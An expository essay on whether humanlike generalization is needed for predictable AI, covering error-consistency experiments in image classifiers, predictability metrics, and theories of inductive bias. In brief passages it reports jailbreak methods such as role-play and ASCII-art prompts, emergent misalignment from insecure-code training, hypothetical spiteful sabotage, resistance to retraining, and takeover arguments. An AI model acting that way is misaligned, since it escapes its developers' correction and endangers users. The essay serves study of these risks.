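# Is humanlike generalization necessary or sufficient for predictable AI behavior?

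## The question and the case for humanlike generalization

Generalization is how a learner handles a case it has not met before. People and AI systems both sometimes generalize wrongly, though often in different cases. A driver in thick fog might misread the 30 on a road sign as an 80. This mistake is easy to understand, and anyone could have predicted that fog would make the driver less reliable. Now suppose that an image classifier, a program that assigns labels to pictures, labels a sharp, well-lit photograph of the same sign "birdhouse". Nobody who looks at the photograph can see why. Some researchers hold that AI systems will behave predictably in unfamiliar conditions only if they generalize as people do. Others reply that people also fail in strange ways, and that there are ways to forecast a machine's failures without making it resemble a person.

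### Training data and what lies beyond it

Developers train a classifier of this kind by collecting a large set of labeled pictures and adjusting the program until its answers mostly match the labels. The *training distribution* is the population those pictures come from, including which objects appear, at which angles, in which weather, and how often. An input is *off-distribution* if it differs systematically from that population. For example, a night photograph is off-distribution for a program trained only on daylight photographs.

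Mathematical theory is much more useful for predicting how machine learning systems will handle familiar inputs than unfamiliar ones. *Aligning Generalisation Between Humans and Machines* (Ilievski, Hammer and colleagues, 2024) reviews three bodies of theory about when a learner will do well on new data, and all three apply to data that resemble the training data. The paper reports that theory covers little about data that differ and offers no guarantees for them in the general case.

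The same review explains why people and machines might differ here. People learn from a few examples, recombine parts they already know, and cope fairly well with noise and changed conditions. Ilievski and colleagues attribute this to a habit of reasoning about causes and to common-sense expectations about physics and human behavior, which come from evolution, experience or both. Statistical learning systems typically rely on correlations instead, and a correlation that held in the training data may fail elsewhere. A program that learned to recognize road signs partly from the pole beneath them may fail on a sign that hangs from a bridge. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) mentions "Clever Hans" effects in image classifiers, named after a horse that appeared to do arithmetic but was picking up cues from its questioner. The failure on the clear photograph may well have come from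 a feature that no human viewer would think of using.

### What "humanlike" can mean

The word "humanlike" covers at least three properties, and an argument that switches between them can seem to prove more than it does. One of these properties is equal accuracy. Suppose a person and a program each label 90 out of 100 pictures correctly. They may miss the same ten pictures or have no misses in common. If their misses were independent, we would expect about one shared miss (0.1 × 0.1 × 100). Their accuracy is equal in every case, but we can infer the program's mistakes from the person's only when they miss the same pictures.

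Making the same errors is therefore a separate property, which researchers measure as *error consistency*, the extent to which two observers fail on the same items beyond what their accuracies alone would produce. A program might also resemble people internally, through *representational alignment*, which means treating the same things as similar that people do, such as placing a whale nearer to a dolphin than to a submarine. This might lead to humanlike errors, but that has to be tested, since two systems could judge similarity the same way and still make different errors.

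*Humanlike generalization* here means responding to new inputs as people would, including making the errors that people make. The definition concerns responses because they matter most directly for forecasting. Ilievski and colleagues take a similar view of teams of people and machines, holding that it is enough for a learned model's output to match human concepts, whatever process produced it. Because people disagree with one another, a range of responses can count as humanlike. How much people agree sets the *human ceiling*, the score that a perfectly humanlike system would reach.

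### Predictability depends on who predicts

It is tempting to think of predictability as something a system simply has, like weight. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* defines it instead relative to a *predictor*, meaning whoever or whatever makes the forecast. The definition starts from a family of possible predictors, limited by a budget *b* of computing power, data or the like, and from a rule that penalizes bad forecasts. Unpredictability is then the lowest expected penalty that any member of the family can reach. In the simple case of one system, one user and one input at a time, the formula is

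$$\mathbb{Q} = \min_{\hat{p} \in \mathcal{F}_b} \; \mathbb{E}\left[\, S\big(\hat{p}(V \mid i, s, u),\, v\big) \right]$$

Here *i* is the input, *s* is the system and *u* is the user. *V* is the outcome to forecast, such as success or safety, and *v* is its actual value. p̂ is the forecast, given as a probability distribution, *S* is the penalty, and F<sub>b</sub> is the family of predictors.

A common penalty is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability the forecaster gave to success and the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure), averaged over many cases. A perfect score is zero.

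The paper illustrates the idea with six imaginary self-driving cars that all have the same average performance, 62.5%, but differ in how their good and bad trips spread over winding roads and foggy weather. The original example includes partly successful trips; the arithmetic is easier if every trip either succeeds or fails. A passenger who knows nothing except the car's overall record can do no better than to forecast 62.5% every time. The expected Brier score is

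0.625 × (1 − 0.625)² + 0.375 × (0 − 0.625)² = 0.625 × 0.375 ≈ 0.234.

Now suppose that this car fails in fog and only in fog, and that fog covers 37.5% of its trips. A passenger who looks out of the window before setting off can forecast success or failure almost perfectly, and the score falls close to zero. The improvement comes from the passenger's information, since the car is the same. In an intermediate case, the car succeeds on nine in ten clear trips and one in six foggy trips. Its average is still 62.5%, and a passenger who knows the weather scores about 0.108, roughly half the penalty of one who does not.

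The choice of predictor family matters as much as the information. Two of the paper's six cars succeed or fail according to a single feature, windingness for one and fog for the other, so a simple curve in one variable predicts each of them well. Another two require both features. For the remaining two, simple curves seem to be of little use even with both features, though a more powerful predictor might find a pattern. In principle, if a system's outcomes involve no chance and the family contains every computable function, unpredictability is zero, although the paper adds that finding the perfect predictor would be intractable in practice. If outcomes do involve chance, no predictor can eliminate the resulting uncertainty. For a coin that lands heads 70% of the time, even an ideal forecaster has an expected loss of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21.

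The claim that an AI system is unpredictable is incomplete unless it specifies who is making the predictions and what they know. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* distinguishes forecasts by people, by the system itself (through the confidence it attaches to its answers), and by a separate model that has learned from the system's past results. A statistician with a system's test records might predict its behavior quite well even when its users can't.

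The car that fails in fog shows how predictability differs from accuracy and from *robustness*, the ability to keep up performance when inputs change. The car is neither very accurate nor robust, but it is predictable. The paper notes that a non-robust system can be useful if people can anticipate the conditions in which it works. Predictability alone is not enough, though, since a car that crashed on every trip would be perfectly predictable. The paper therefore favors systems that both perform well and are easy to predict, and it treats the balance between the two as a trade-off.

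Predicting what a system will do is also different from predicting whether it will be right. The paper's example is a classifier that gives everything the same label. If that label is "cat", we always know what the classifier will answer, but to predict whether its next answer will be correct, we have to work out whether the next picture shows a cat, which is the problem the classifier was meant to solve.

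### Necessary, sufficient, or merely useful

Humanlike generalization is *necessary* for predictability if no system that generalizes differently from people can be predictable off-distribution. Read strictly, a single system whose errors are unlike human errors but can still be forecast would refute this claim. Humanlike generalization is *sufficient* if every system that generalizes as people do is predictable, which would be false if even one such system kept surprising its forecasters.

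Both claims are vague until we specify who is making the prediction. A passenger in a self-driving car who has only common sense to go on might need the car to be humanlike to predict what it will do, while an engineer with logs of a million trips might not. The weaker claim that making a system more humanlike makes it easier to predict, other things being equal, is easier to defend. But it is less interesting for safety, because it leaves open whether another way to make systems predictable would be easier or better.

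### The case for humanlikeness

People can predict how others will behave by imagining themselves in the same situation. A driver can judge whether a stranger will misread a sign in fog by imagining looking at it. This method requires no test data and extends to situations that have never occurred, provided that one can imagine them. That matters off-distribution, where records of past tests are thinnest but people can still at least attempt a prediction. If an AI system went wrong where people go wrong, every user could apply this method to predict its errors from the first day.

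Schneier and Sanders (2025), in their essay *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, start from the premise that life experience makes it fairly easy to guess when and where people will make mistakes. They appeal to everyday knowledge and cite no experiment. The premise is plausible for common slips, but only tests can settle how accurately people predict what other people or AI systems will do.

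They give more specific reasons why human errors are easy to guess. Human errors come at the edges of a person's knowledge. Most people would go wrong on calculus problems, and someone who makes one mistake in calculus will probably make others. Errors also rise and fall with fatigue and distraction. And people tend to show when they don't know something. Someone who is bad at calculus is likely to answer some of the questions with "I don't know", which shows some *calibration*, a match between how confident people say they are and how often they are right. A forecaster can use all of these features to improve their Brier score, much as the passenger uses the weather.

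In their January 2025 essay, Schneier and Sanders argued that large language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text to generate new text, lacked this pattern. They described the models' errors as seemingly random in time and spread fairly evenly across subjects. A model might be as likely to output that cabbages eat goats as to make a calculus mistake, and its answer would sound equally confident either way. A manager who sees a model give good answers about what makes a product profitable still cannot be sure that it will avoid basic errors about what money is.

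The essay offers no measurements to support this description, which concerns the models of its day. There is some evidence against the even spread it describes. The revised text of *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* cites a 2024 finding by Zhou and colleagues that human ratings of a question's difficulty predict quite well whether language models will answer it correctly, though people made poor use of this when they had to spot errors. Some oddities of language models are also found in humans. Schneier and Sanders point out that small changes of wording can drastically alter a model's answer, as they can for people answering opinion polls. Some of the tricks that get a model to break its rules, such as pretending to be someone else, are old confidence tricks. Others would not fool a person, such as when one group of researchers got models to answer dangerous questions by spelling them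 out in pictures made of typed characters.

Another argument, which may be the strongest because it does not depend on any one user's insight, is that institutions already have ways to guard against human mistakes. People have developed these routines over centuries. Casinos rotate their dealers, who grow careless at repetitive tasks. Hospital staff mark the limb before surgery and count the instruments afterwards. Bookkeepers enter each sum twice, and appellate courts review lower courts' decisions. Each routine relies on a prediction, usually unstated, about where errors will occur. Hospital staff count the instruments, for example, because surgical teams are known to leave them inside patients. Schneier and Sanders argue that, to the extent that AI systems make humanlike mistakes, people can use these same routines to check the systems' output. Staff selection is another safeguard, since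 people rarely make bizarre and inconsistent mistakes, and those who do often do not reach positions where they make important decisions.

The case for humanlike generalization depends on machines making the same kinds of errors as people. Equal accuracy would not help the hospital. If a machine left objects in patients exactly as often as surgeons do, but they were objects that nobody thought to count, the check would miss them. Similar internal representations would help only if they led to similar errors.

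One of the two research directions Schneier and Sanders propose is to engineer language models that make more humanlike mistakes. They suggest adapting reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training favors the kinds they rate highly, so that it penalizes unintelligible mistakes more than intelligible ones. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* reports that Zhou and colleagues have similarly proposed penalizing errors on easy tasks more heavily than errors on hard ones, and using human expectations to make models abstain from tasks beyond their abilities. Either proposal would bring a model's failures closer to where people expect them.

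The other approach is to leave the mistakes as they are and build new systems to catch them. One method, which human experts would not tolerate for long, is to ask a model the same question many times in slightly different words and combine the answers. This corrects errors rather than predicting them, although disagreement among the answers is a useful warning that something is wrong. Asking a model to check its own work also helps somewhat, but a model can produce a plausible explanation for an absurd answer.

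The essay recommends both directions, which matters for the question of necessity. If new safeguards can make unfamiliar errors manageable, a machine need not err like a person for people to rely on it. The essay supports the claim that humanlike errors would be convenient, perhaps enormously so, because the tools for dealing with them already exist. Showing that humanlike generalization is necessary requires the further premise that, in untested conditions, no other predictor does as well as a person's imagination.

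## Whether humanlikeness and predictability imply each other in principle

The table gives a case for each combination of the two properties, including one that shows humanlike generalization isn't strictly necessary for predictable behavior and one that shows it isn't strictly sufficient. In each case, the predictor has ordinary knowledge of the world but no test records.

| | Predictable | Not predictable |
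|---|---|---|
| Humanlike | People looking at a well-known visual illusion | People whose choices surprise their own friends |
| Not humanlike | A calculator | A language model that can do advanced mathematics but ranks 9.11 above 9.9 |

Humanlike generalization is not strictly necessary for predictability. A calculator multiplies long numbers without the slips that people make, and anyone can predict that its answer will be right. A system that always fails is predictable too. The calculator arguably doesn't generalize at all, since a programmer gave it the rules of arithmetic, but some systems that learn are just as easy to predict. Suppose a straight line fitted to the heights of children aged two to ten comes out at 75 centimeters plus 6 for each year of age. At age 40 it gives 75 + 6 × 40 = 315 centimeters. No person would guess that an adult is over three meters tall, yet anyone with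 a ruler can work out beforehand what the line will give at any age, even far outside the training data, where its answers are useless.

Humanlike generalization is not strictly sufficient for predictability, because people are humanlike by definition and still surprise one another. *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book about the dangers of advanced AI, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, notes that many people have wrongly assumed someone else would act as they would, and that some have died as a result. The site gives no figures, but one such case is enough to refute strict sufficiency. Skill can also make people unpredictable. A club chess player can't predict a world champion's next move, because if he could, he would play as well as the champion. He can still predict with some confidence that he will lose.

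The other two cases show that human errors can be predictable and that machine errors can be hard to predict. Illusions fool most people in the same way. The language model made a mistake about decimals that Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, mention as not very humanlike. A child might make it, but not a child who could also do advanced mathematics. People who have read about this error can now predict it, but they still can't say what the next one will be.

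### Two weaker claims

Humanlikeness may be necessary for predictability only when the user is untrained and the system is general-purpose. People ask chatbots about anything, so nobody can list the possible inputs in advance. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* notes that developers of such systems have no specification to verify them against and no single task to maximize performance on. A newcomer who also lacks test records might be able to predict the system only by imagining what a person would do.

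But a user can forecast more simply by relying on the system's average accuracy. If a chatbot is right 99% of the time, a user who gives every answer a 99% chance of being right has an expected Brier score of 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099. That is less than a tenth of the penalty (0.108) for the passenger who checked the weather before riding in a fairly unreliable car. The user needs to know only the chatbot's accuracy, and the score is the same whether or not its errors look human.

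The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025), in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, makes a similar point about image classifiers. Classifiers misidentify altered pictures that would not fool a person, which suggests that they work in a somewhat alien way, but they may still be reliable enough for practical use, even outside their training distribution. Carlsmith accepts that we would be more confident in a classifier if we knew it worked as people do, but replies that this is only one possible source of confidence. His view of how well classifiers handle new conditions is an impression, and he says he is not an expert on the evidence.

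An average over past questions may not hold for new kinds of question, and it doesn't tell a user which answers belong to the bad 1%. Someone who asks about a drug dose wants to know whether that particular answer is right. Humanlike errors would help, but so would a reliable warning from the system or from a second model trained on its past errors. Humanlike generalization is therefore necessary only for users who have no such warning, and whether one can be built for them is an engineering question.

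The other weaker claim is that humanlikeness is sufficient for forecasting the typical case, though not the worst case. Suppose 9,999 people in 10,000 would behave harmlessly in some situation, and a system's responses follow the same proportions. A forecast of harmless behavior will then be right 99.99% of the time. Yet if the situation arises a million times, we should expect about 100 harmful responses, and more if somebody is looking for inputs that provoke them. Carlsmith agrees that we should demand far more reliability from an AI that could destroy the world than from an image classifier. He adds that the standard argument for AI takeover, if it works, applies even to AIs with excellent human morals, since a powerful enough system with long-term goals might find a route to power compatible with its morals.

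Even a typical person's behavior is uncertain when no person has ever been in the system's position. Marks and colleagues would like AI assistants to be comfortable with being switched off and able to coordinate with many copies of themselves. We can ask what a typical person would do as one of a thousand copies, but we have no record to check the answer against.

### Many rules fit the same data

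A more theoretical argument for humanlikeness starts from the fact that training data never determine what a learner should do next. The philosopher Nelson Goodman illustrated this in the 1950s with the invented word "grue". An object is grue if it is green and examined before some future date, or if it is blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" therefore fit the evidence equally well, but they predict different colors for the first emerald dug up after that date.

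Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, show how large the problem is with a small example. A rule turns each whole number from 0 to 18 into a whole number from 0 to 18. We learn that it turns 4 into 4, 8 into 8 and 11 into 11. What does it do to 0? Each of the 16 inputs that we haven't seen could have any of 19 outputs, so 19<sup>16</sup> rules fit the data, about 288 quintillion. Exactly one nineteenth of them turn 0 into 0, one nineteenth turn it into 1, and so on. Most people would guess that the rule leaves every number unchanged. But the following rule fits just as well:

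$$f(x) = x + (x-4)(x-8)(x-11) \pmod{19}$$

"Mod 19" means we keep only the remainder after dividing by 19. The product is zero at 4, 8 and 11, so the rule agrees with all three observations. At 0 the product is −352, which leaves a remainder of 9, so the rule turns 0 into 9.

To make any prediction, a learner needs an *inductive bias*, a preference among rules that all fit the data. Ebtekar and colleagues argue that experience alone can't supply this bias, even though simple rules have worked well in the past, because choosing a bias is itself a learning problem and the same count applies to it. They imagine creatures that each follow a fixed rule from birth and die when it gives a wrong answer. The survivors of tests on 4, 8 and 11 all got those three right, but if the original population contained all possible rules in equal numbers, only one survivor in 19 will pass the next test on a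 new number, which is no better than chance. Evolution can favor creatures that generalize well only if the starting population was already uneven.

Defenders of humanlike generalization can argue that a machine should share our bias because nobody can check 288 quintillion rules, but we can tell which one a person would pick, since we would pick it too. Critics reply that any known bias would make the machine just as predictable. No sensible person shares the bias of the straight line that makes adults three meters tall, yet we can predict its output perfectly.

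The critics are right in principle, but being able to state a bias is different from being able to work out what it implies. Ebtekar and colleagues favor a bias toward short computer programs, known as Solomonoff induction, which averages the predictions of all possible programs and gives shorter ones more weight. The bias has an exact definition, but no computer can carry out the full calculation, and which programs count as short depends on the programming language. Nobody can write down the human bias, but we can apply it in seconds by asking ourselves what we would guess. The engineers who train a neural network know their full training procedure but still can't tell from it which rule the network will learn.

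Some systems avoid this difficulty. According to Ilievski and colleagues, people can inspect models built from explicit knowledge, such as causal models, to see how the models will handle new situations. But these methods work only where someone can formalize a theory of the domain with reasonable effort. The human bias therefore has a practical advantage for a general-purpose assistant that it doesn't have for a narrow tool.

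Carlsmith objects to using the counting argument to justify pessimism. If the number of rules that fit the data were enough to prevent good generalization, machine learning would rarely work on new inputs, but it often does. Counting gives all the rules equal weight, while training favors some over others. The argument proves that a trained system has some bias, but not that the bias is very different from ours.

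Carlsmith also describes something like grue for motives. He imagines an AI that cares about "schmonesty", which produces honest behavior throughout training and testing but differs from honesty in certain other cases. He argues that safety depends on whether the AI departs from its instructions on the dangerous inputs it actually meets, and whether the result is catastrophic. That seems right as a standard for safety, but a forecaster still has to find out where honesty and schmonesty diverge, and Carlsmith grants that alien motives make this harder.

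### Similar behavior from different mechanisms

More testing would rule out some of the candidate rules, but test results can mislead us about the abilities behind them. Linguists and psychologists distinguish *competence* from *performance*, a distinction Noam Chomsky made famous. *Second-Order Systematicity of Associative Learning* describes competence as what someone can do in favorable conditions, and performance as what they actually do when other factors interfere. For example, someone whose view of a page is blocked can't read it but still knows how to read.

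The psychologist Chaz Firestone applied the distinction to comparisons between people and machines. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* reports his argument that their scores may reflect how researchers gave each the task rather than what each can do. A person who sees a picture for a fifth of a second and a program that processes every pixel have not really taken the same test, so a difference in their scores may exaggerate the difference in their abilities.

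Systems with equal scores can also use different mechanisms. In *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021) studied visual reasoning tasks that earlier researchers had thought might require feedback, in which later stages of processing send signals back to earlier ones. They found that feedback might not be necessary. If so, success on such a task doesn't show whether a system uses feedback.

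In 1996, in his first game against IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, the world champion Garry Kasparov saw it give up a pawn for a better position. He later called this "a wonderful and extremely human move". A human player might have found it through a feel for the arrangement of the pawns, but Deep Blue searched through an enormous number of continuations and scored the results with a fairly simple formula.

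Kasparov still won the match. He explained afterwards that he had avoided giving the computer a concrete goal to calculate toward, because without one it drifted with no plan. He had predicted its behavior from its programming, without assuming that it played like a person. This counts against the claim that humanlikeness is necessary for predictability, at least when an expert is predicting. But his success in predicting one machine did not extend to its successor. He concluded that he had a few years left before a computer would beat him, and he lost to Deep Blue in 1997.

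Two systems that behave alike on tests but work through different mechanisms may behave differently on untested inputs. This does not always happen. Deep Blue chose chess moves differently from human players, yet it kept finding good moves in new positions. A close match on tested items is evidence of a match on similar items. How far the match extends beyond those depends on whether the mechanisms would respond to new inputs in the same way.

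### Putting oneself in the machine's place

The *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website warns against expecting a machine to behave mechanically, as it says Kasparov did before he saw the pawn sacrifice, and against expecting one to behave like a person. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that imagining ourselves in someone else's place works better the more alike we are. They suggest that old science-fiction magazines showed insect-like aliens carrying off beautiful women because the illustrators imagined themselves in the alien's place without asking why it would find a woman attractive.

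Yudkowsky and Soares reject predicting AI behavior from human feelings, even when the prediction favors their own conclusions. For example, they don't accept that future AIs will turn on us because they resent having worked without pay. A machine could be highly intelligent without the machinery that makes humans vengeful, so we can't assume without further argument that it would feel as we do. They think forecasters should look instead at how the system is made and how it behaves.

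The best reply tries to meet this demand for a further argument. Marks and colleagues point out that a language model first learns to predict a vast amount of human writing, which requires it to model the people and characters in that writing. Later training selects and refines one character, the helpful assistant. On this view, it is reasonable to ask what the assistant wants, as we would about a character in a novel, even though it may be a mistake to treat the underlying network as a person. For instance, if the assistant objects to harmful requests, we can predict that it would also object to retraining that made it comply with them.

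The two sides directly disagree about resentment. Marks and colleagues think that an assistant that sees itself as mistreated might sabotage its developer out of spite, because a character in its position might do so. A network with a good model of how resentful people behave could do this without human emotional machinery.

Marks and colleagues' evidence includes some strange training results. When researchers trained models to write insecure code in answer to simple programming requests, the models also began to express wishes to harm people or take over the world. Training on the same code did not have this broad effect when the requests explicitly asked for insecure code. Marks and colleagues compare this to praising a child, who learns to bully if praised for bullying but learns acting if praised for playing a bully in a school play. The comparison fits both results well, but the first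 result was unexpected, and it is easier to explain such a result afterwards than to predict it.

Marks and colleagues also have to explain errors such as the one about decimals. They suggest that the model is trying to portray a competent assistant but can't do it properly, much as a novelist who believes that water boils at 50°C will write a scientist who believes it too. This is plausible, but it means the theory might help us predict only what the assistant will try to do, not where it will fail.

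The character also does not have to be human. In one test, experimenters started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with words about hiding a secret goal, and the model gave making paperclips as the goal, a stock example from stories about dangerous AI. Few people would have predicted this by imagining themselves in Claude's place, but someone who knew that the training text included those stories might have. This supports the critics' point that any known bias would be enough for prediction.

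Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of an assistant's behavior the character explains. Programs have learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level without human examples, so training can produce goal-directed behavior that isn't based on human characters. More training after the first stage might do the same in language models. Their impression is that their theory did not become a worse guide during 2025, when such training grew substantially, but they offer no measurement of this.

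## Comparing human and model errors on altered images

Researchers have compared the errors of people and machines most thoroughly in image recognition. They show both the same altered pictures and compare their answers picture by picture. They alter the pictures because people and good classifiers get nearly all clear photographs right, which leaves few errors to compare. Blurred, noisy or repainted pictures cause more errors and are also off-distribution for programs that learned from ordinary photographs.

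### Measuring shared errors

Suppose a person and a model each label 80 of 100 pictures correctly. They agree on a picture, in the sense that matters here, if both get it right or both get it wrong. If their errors were independent, we would expect both to be right on 64 pictures (0.8 × 0.8) and both to be wrong on 4 (0.2 × 0.2), which makes 68 agreements. Now suppose that they actually agree on 80. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, measure error consistency with a statistic called Cohen's kappa, which divides the agreement beyond chance by the most there could be:

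$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed} - \text{chance}}{1 - \text{chance}} = \frac{0.80 - 0.68}{1 - 0.68} = 0.375$$

Kappa is 1 if two observers fail on the same pictures, 0 if their errors overlap as much as expected by chance, and negative if they overlap less. The correction for chance matters most when both observers are very accurate. Two observers who are each right 95% of the time but never miss the same picture still agree on 90% of pictures, and their kappa is about −0.05.

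We can use kappa to forecast the model's errors. If the person and the model each get 80 of 100 pictures right and agree on 80, they are both right on 70 and both wrong on 10. The model therefore fails on half of the 20 pictures that the person gets wrong, and on 10 of the 80 that the person gets right. If we knew only the model's accuracy, we would put the chance of failure at 20% for every picture. If we also know which pictures the person got wrong, we can raise it to 50% for those and lower it to 12.5% for the rest.

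This improves the forecast only modestly, lowering the expected Brier score from 0.16 to 0.1375, a reduction of 14%. The proportional reduction equals κ² when the two observers are equally accurate and is at least κ² when their accuracies differ, so κ would have to be about 0.7 to guarantee that the score is halved. The forecaster in this example also knows how a real person did on the same picture, while a user who only imagines looking at it has less information.

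### Experiments from 2018 to 2021

Robert Geirhos and colleagues at the University of Tübingen ran the best-known series of these comparisons. For the first, *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (Geirhos, Medina Temme et al., 2018), they collected 82,880 human answers in a laboratory. Each picture appeared for a fifth of a second, followed by a pattern of noise, and the viewer chose one of 16 categories such as dog, car or chair. They gave the same task to three convolutional networks, which slide small filters across a picture to detect local patterns. The short exposure was meant to limit feedback in the viewers' brains, because the networks had no feedback.

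People and networks did about equally well after minor color changes. People did better on all the other alterations, slightly when the contrast was low and by more when the pictures were noisy, blurred or rotated. As the pictures got worse, people kept using all 16 categories about equally often, but the networks assigned more and more pictures to just a few categories. One network, ResNet-152, labeled almost every picture with strong noise "bottle".

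Anyone who had watched ResNet-152 label a few dozen of these noisy pictures could predict its next answer nearly every time, even though no one would guess "bottle" by imagining the picture.

The researchers then trained new networks on altered pictures. A network trained on one kind of alteration beat people on that kind by a large margin, but the training rarely helped it with other kinds. The researchers also trained two networks on every kind of alteration but one. One network's training left out uniform noise, which randomly shifts the brightness of each pixel, and the other's left out salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white. Each network was right only 11 to 14% of the time on the noise left out of its training, compared with about 6% for guessing and above 70% for a network trained on that noise.

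The two kinds of noise look much alike to people, so a user who saw a network cope with one would expect it to cope with the other, and would be badly wrong. This is good evidence that untrained users need humanlike systems, because the mistake comes from assuming that the network treats images as similar whenever people do. It is weaker evidence about engineers, who could have found the problem if they had thought to test the network on the second kind of noise.

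*Beyond accuracy* tested whether people and networks fail on the same pictures. It reused an experiment in which ten people had labeled 1,280 "cue conflict" pictures, each combining the shape of one thing with the surface texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. An answer counted as correct if it named the shape. The paper compared people with sixteen standard convolutional networks and CORnet-S, a network with feedback. CORnet-S's designers modeled it on the primate visual system, and it led a benchmark for matching brain activity.

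| Pair compared on cue-conflict pictures | Kappa |
|---|---|
| One person and another (average) | 0.331 |
| People and AlexNet, a network from 2012 | 0.080 |
| People and ResNet-50 | 0.068 |
| People and CORnet-S | 0.066 |
| ResNet-50 and CORnet-S | 0.711 |

The networks failed on almost the same pictures as one another, but these had little relation to the pictures people failed on. The brain-inspired design made no difference. Networks that were more accurate on ordinary photographs made more humanlike errors on silhouettes, but not on cue-conflict pictures or line drawings.

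Under the κ² rule, knowing how one person did reduces the penalty for forecasting how another did by at least 11%, while knowing how ResNet-50 did reduces the penalty for forecasting how CORnet-S did by at least half. These two networks were much easier to forecast from each other than people were. Errors that look random to us can be highly regular, and a second network's errors may reveal the regularity when a human observer can't.

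*Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) argues that low consistency between people and networks is at least partly due to their different accuracies. People identified 75% of the silhouettes correctly, and the networks averaged 54%. Even if a network with that average accuracy missed every silhouette that people missed, kappa would be only 0.56, because the network would also miss many that people got right. A low kappa can therefore understate how useful human errors are as a warning that a network will fail.

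The same paper questions the very high scores between networks. In its own data, which included recordings from monkeys' brains, networks were about as consistent with one another (0.23) as the monkeys were (0.22), and it attributes the higher scores in earlier work to biases toward certain answers. This is a serious objection for someone who wants to explain vision, but it need not concern a forecaster, because a bias that two networks share still helps to predict one network's answers from the other's.

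The other reason is sample size. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) calculates how much kappa varies by chance, recommends at least 1,000 trials per classifier, and finds that many results from an influential benchmark are not statistically reliable. The cue-conflict experiment meets the 1,000-trial minimum, but the experiments with silhouettes and line drawings used only 160 pictures each.

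The third large comparison, *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021), found that the accuracy gap was closing. It tested 52 models and collected 85,120 answers from 90 people on 17 sets of altered pictures. The models included vision transformers, which cut a picture into patches and relate every patch to every other, and CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on 400 million pictures with accompanying text. The best models were now more accurate than people on most of the 17 sets, although people still saw each picture for only a fifth of a second and might have done better with more time.

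People were still more robust than models on five sets of altered images (sketches, silhouettes, line drawings, cue-conflict pictures and blurred pictures). On these sets, the more accurate models also made more humanlike errors. On sketches, CLIP and a few other models with very large training sets came close to the level of error consistency between people. On the other twelve sets, where models had overtaken people in accuracy, a large gap in error consistency remained, and better models did not narrow it. Noisy Student, a model trained on 300 million pictures, beat people by a wide margin overall but scored poorly on error consistency.

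Training data seemed to matter more than network design. On line drawings, two quite different networks trained on the same photographs had a kappa of 0.68. Two networks of the same design had a kappa of only 0.10 when one was trained on the photographs and the other on versions repainted in various artistic styles. On silhouettes the difference was small (0.71 against 0.67), so the pattern isn't universal. Geirhos and colleagues suggest that networks learn whatever shortcuts their training pictures contain, so networks trained on the same pictures learn the same shortcuts. If so, someone trying to predict a network's errors should look first at its training data.

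### Ranking alterations by human difficulty

An average over 17 sets of pictures mixes mild blur with noise so strong that nobody can see anything. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, reanalyzed 14 of the sets after sorting the pictures by how hard people found them. The usual settings can't do this, because there is no way to say how many units of blur equal one unit of noise. Xu and colleagues instead convert accuracy *a* into its logit, ln(*a* / (1 − *a*)), which spreads out values close to 100%, and compute

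$$\Delta = \frac{\bar{l}_d - \bar{l}_{ud}}{s_{ud}}$$

Here *l̄*<sub>d</sub> is people's average logit on the altered pictures, and *l̄*<sub>ud</sub> and *s*<sub>ud</sub> are the average and standard deviation on unaltered ones. The unaltered average was 2.14, or about 89% correct, and the standard deviation was 0.28. An alteration that lowers people's accuracy to 75% (a logit of 1.10) scores about −3.7, and one that lowers it to 50% (a logit of 0) scores about −7.6. Alterations that look nothing alike, such as blurring a picture and removing everything except its fine detail, can get the same score.

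The scores fall into four groups. People do about as well in the *reference* group as on normal pictures, moderately worse in the *near* group, and much worse in the *far* group. In the *extreme* group they do no better than chance, so the researchers leave it out of the comparison.

They tested 31 models from three families: convolutional networks, vision transformers, and vision-language models such as CLIP, which learn from pictures and text together. They ranked the models by dividing each model's agreement with people by people's agreement with one another, so a score of 1 would mean that a model agreed with people as much as people agreed with one another. The agreement measure combined error consistency with *misclassification agreement*, which measures whether two observers gave the same wrong answer on pictures they both got wrong.

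Vision-language models made the most consistently humanlike errors. Convolutional networks made more humanlike errors than vision transformers on near pictures, but vision transformers made more humanlike errors on far pictures, where they were about as humanlike as vision-language models. (The paper's introduction reverses convolutional networks and vision transformers, but its statistical tests and abstract agree on the order given here.) Under strong blur or noise, the error consistency between convolutional networks and people fell almost to zero.

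This reversal is a problem for anyone who wants to certify a model as humanlike and then rely on it. A user who saw a convolutional network fail on roughly the same slightly degraded pictures as people would wrongly expect the same of badly degraded ones, where predicting failures matters most. Vision transformers were often more accurate than convolutional networks on clear pictures, but their errors on slightly degraded ones were less humanlike.

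Overall, no model's wrong answers matched people's nearly as closely as people's matched each other's, although several models came close on some mild alterations. The 31 models are fairly old designs, and none is a current general-purpose assistant that accepts images, so the gap for those assistants may be larger or smaller.

The ceiling set by human agreement is lower for far pictures than for near ones. On near pictures, people agreed about equally well across all kinds of alteration, which suggests that some pictures are harder for everyone. On far pictures, they agreed less, especially when the pictures were blurred or reduced to fine detail, and errors depended more on the individual viewer. A perfectly humanlike model would score 1 on both groups, but its errors on far pictures would be harder to predict from a person's.

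Low contrast was an exception. Even on very faint pictures, people agreed strongly about which ones they could recognize, but their wrong answers rarely matched. One could therefore forecast quite well whether a humanlike system would succeed on such a picture, but not what it would answer if it failed.

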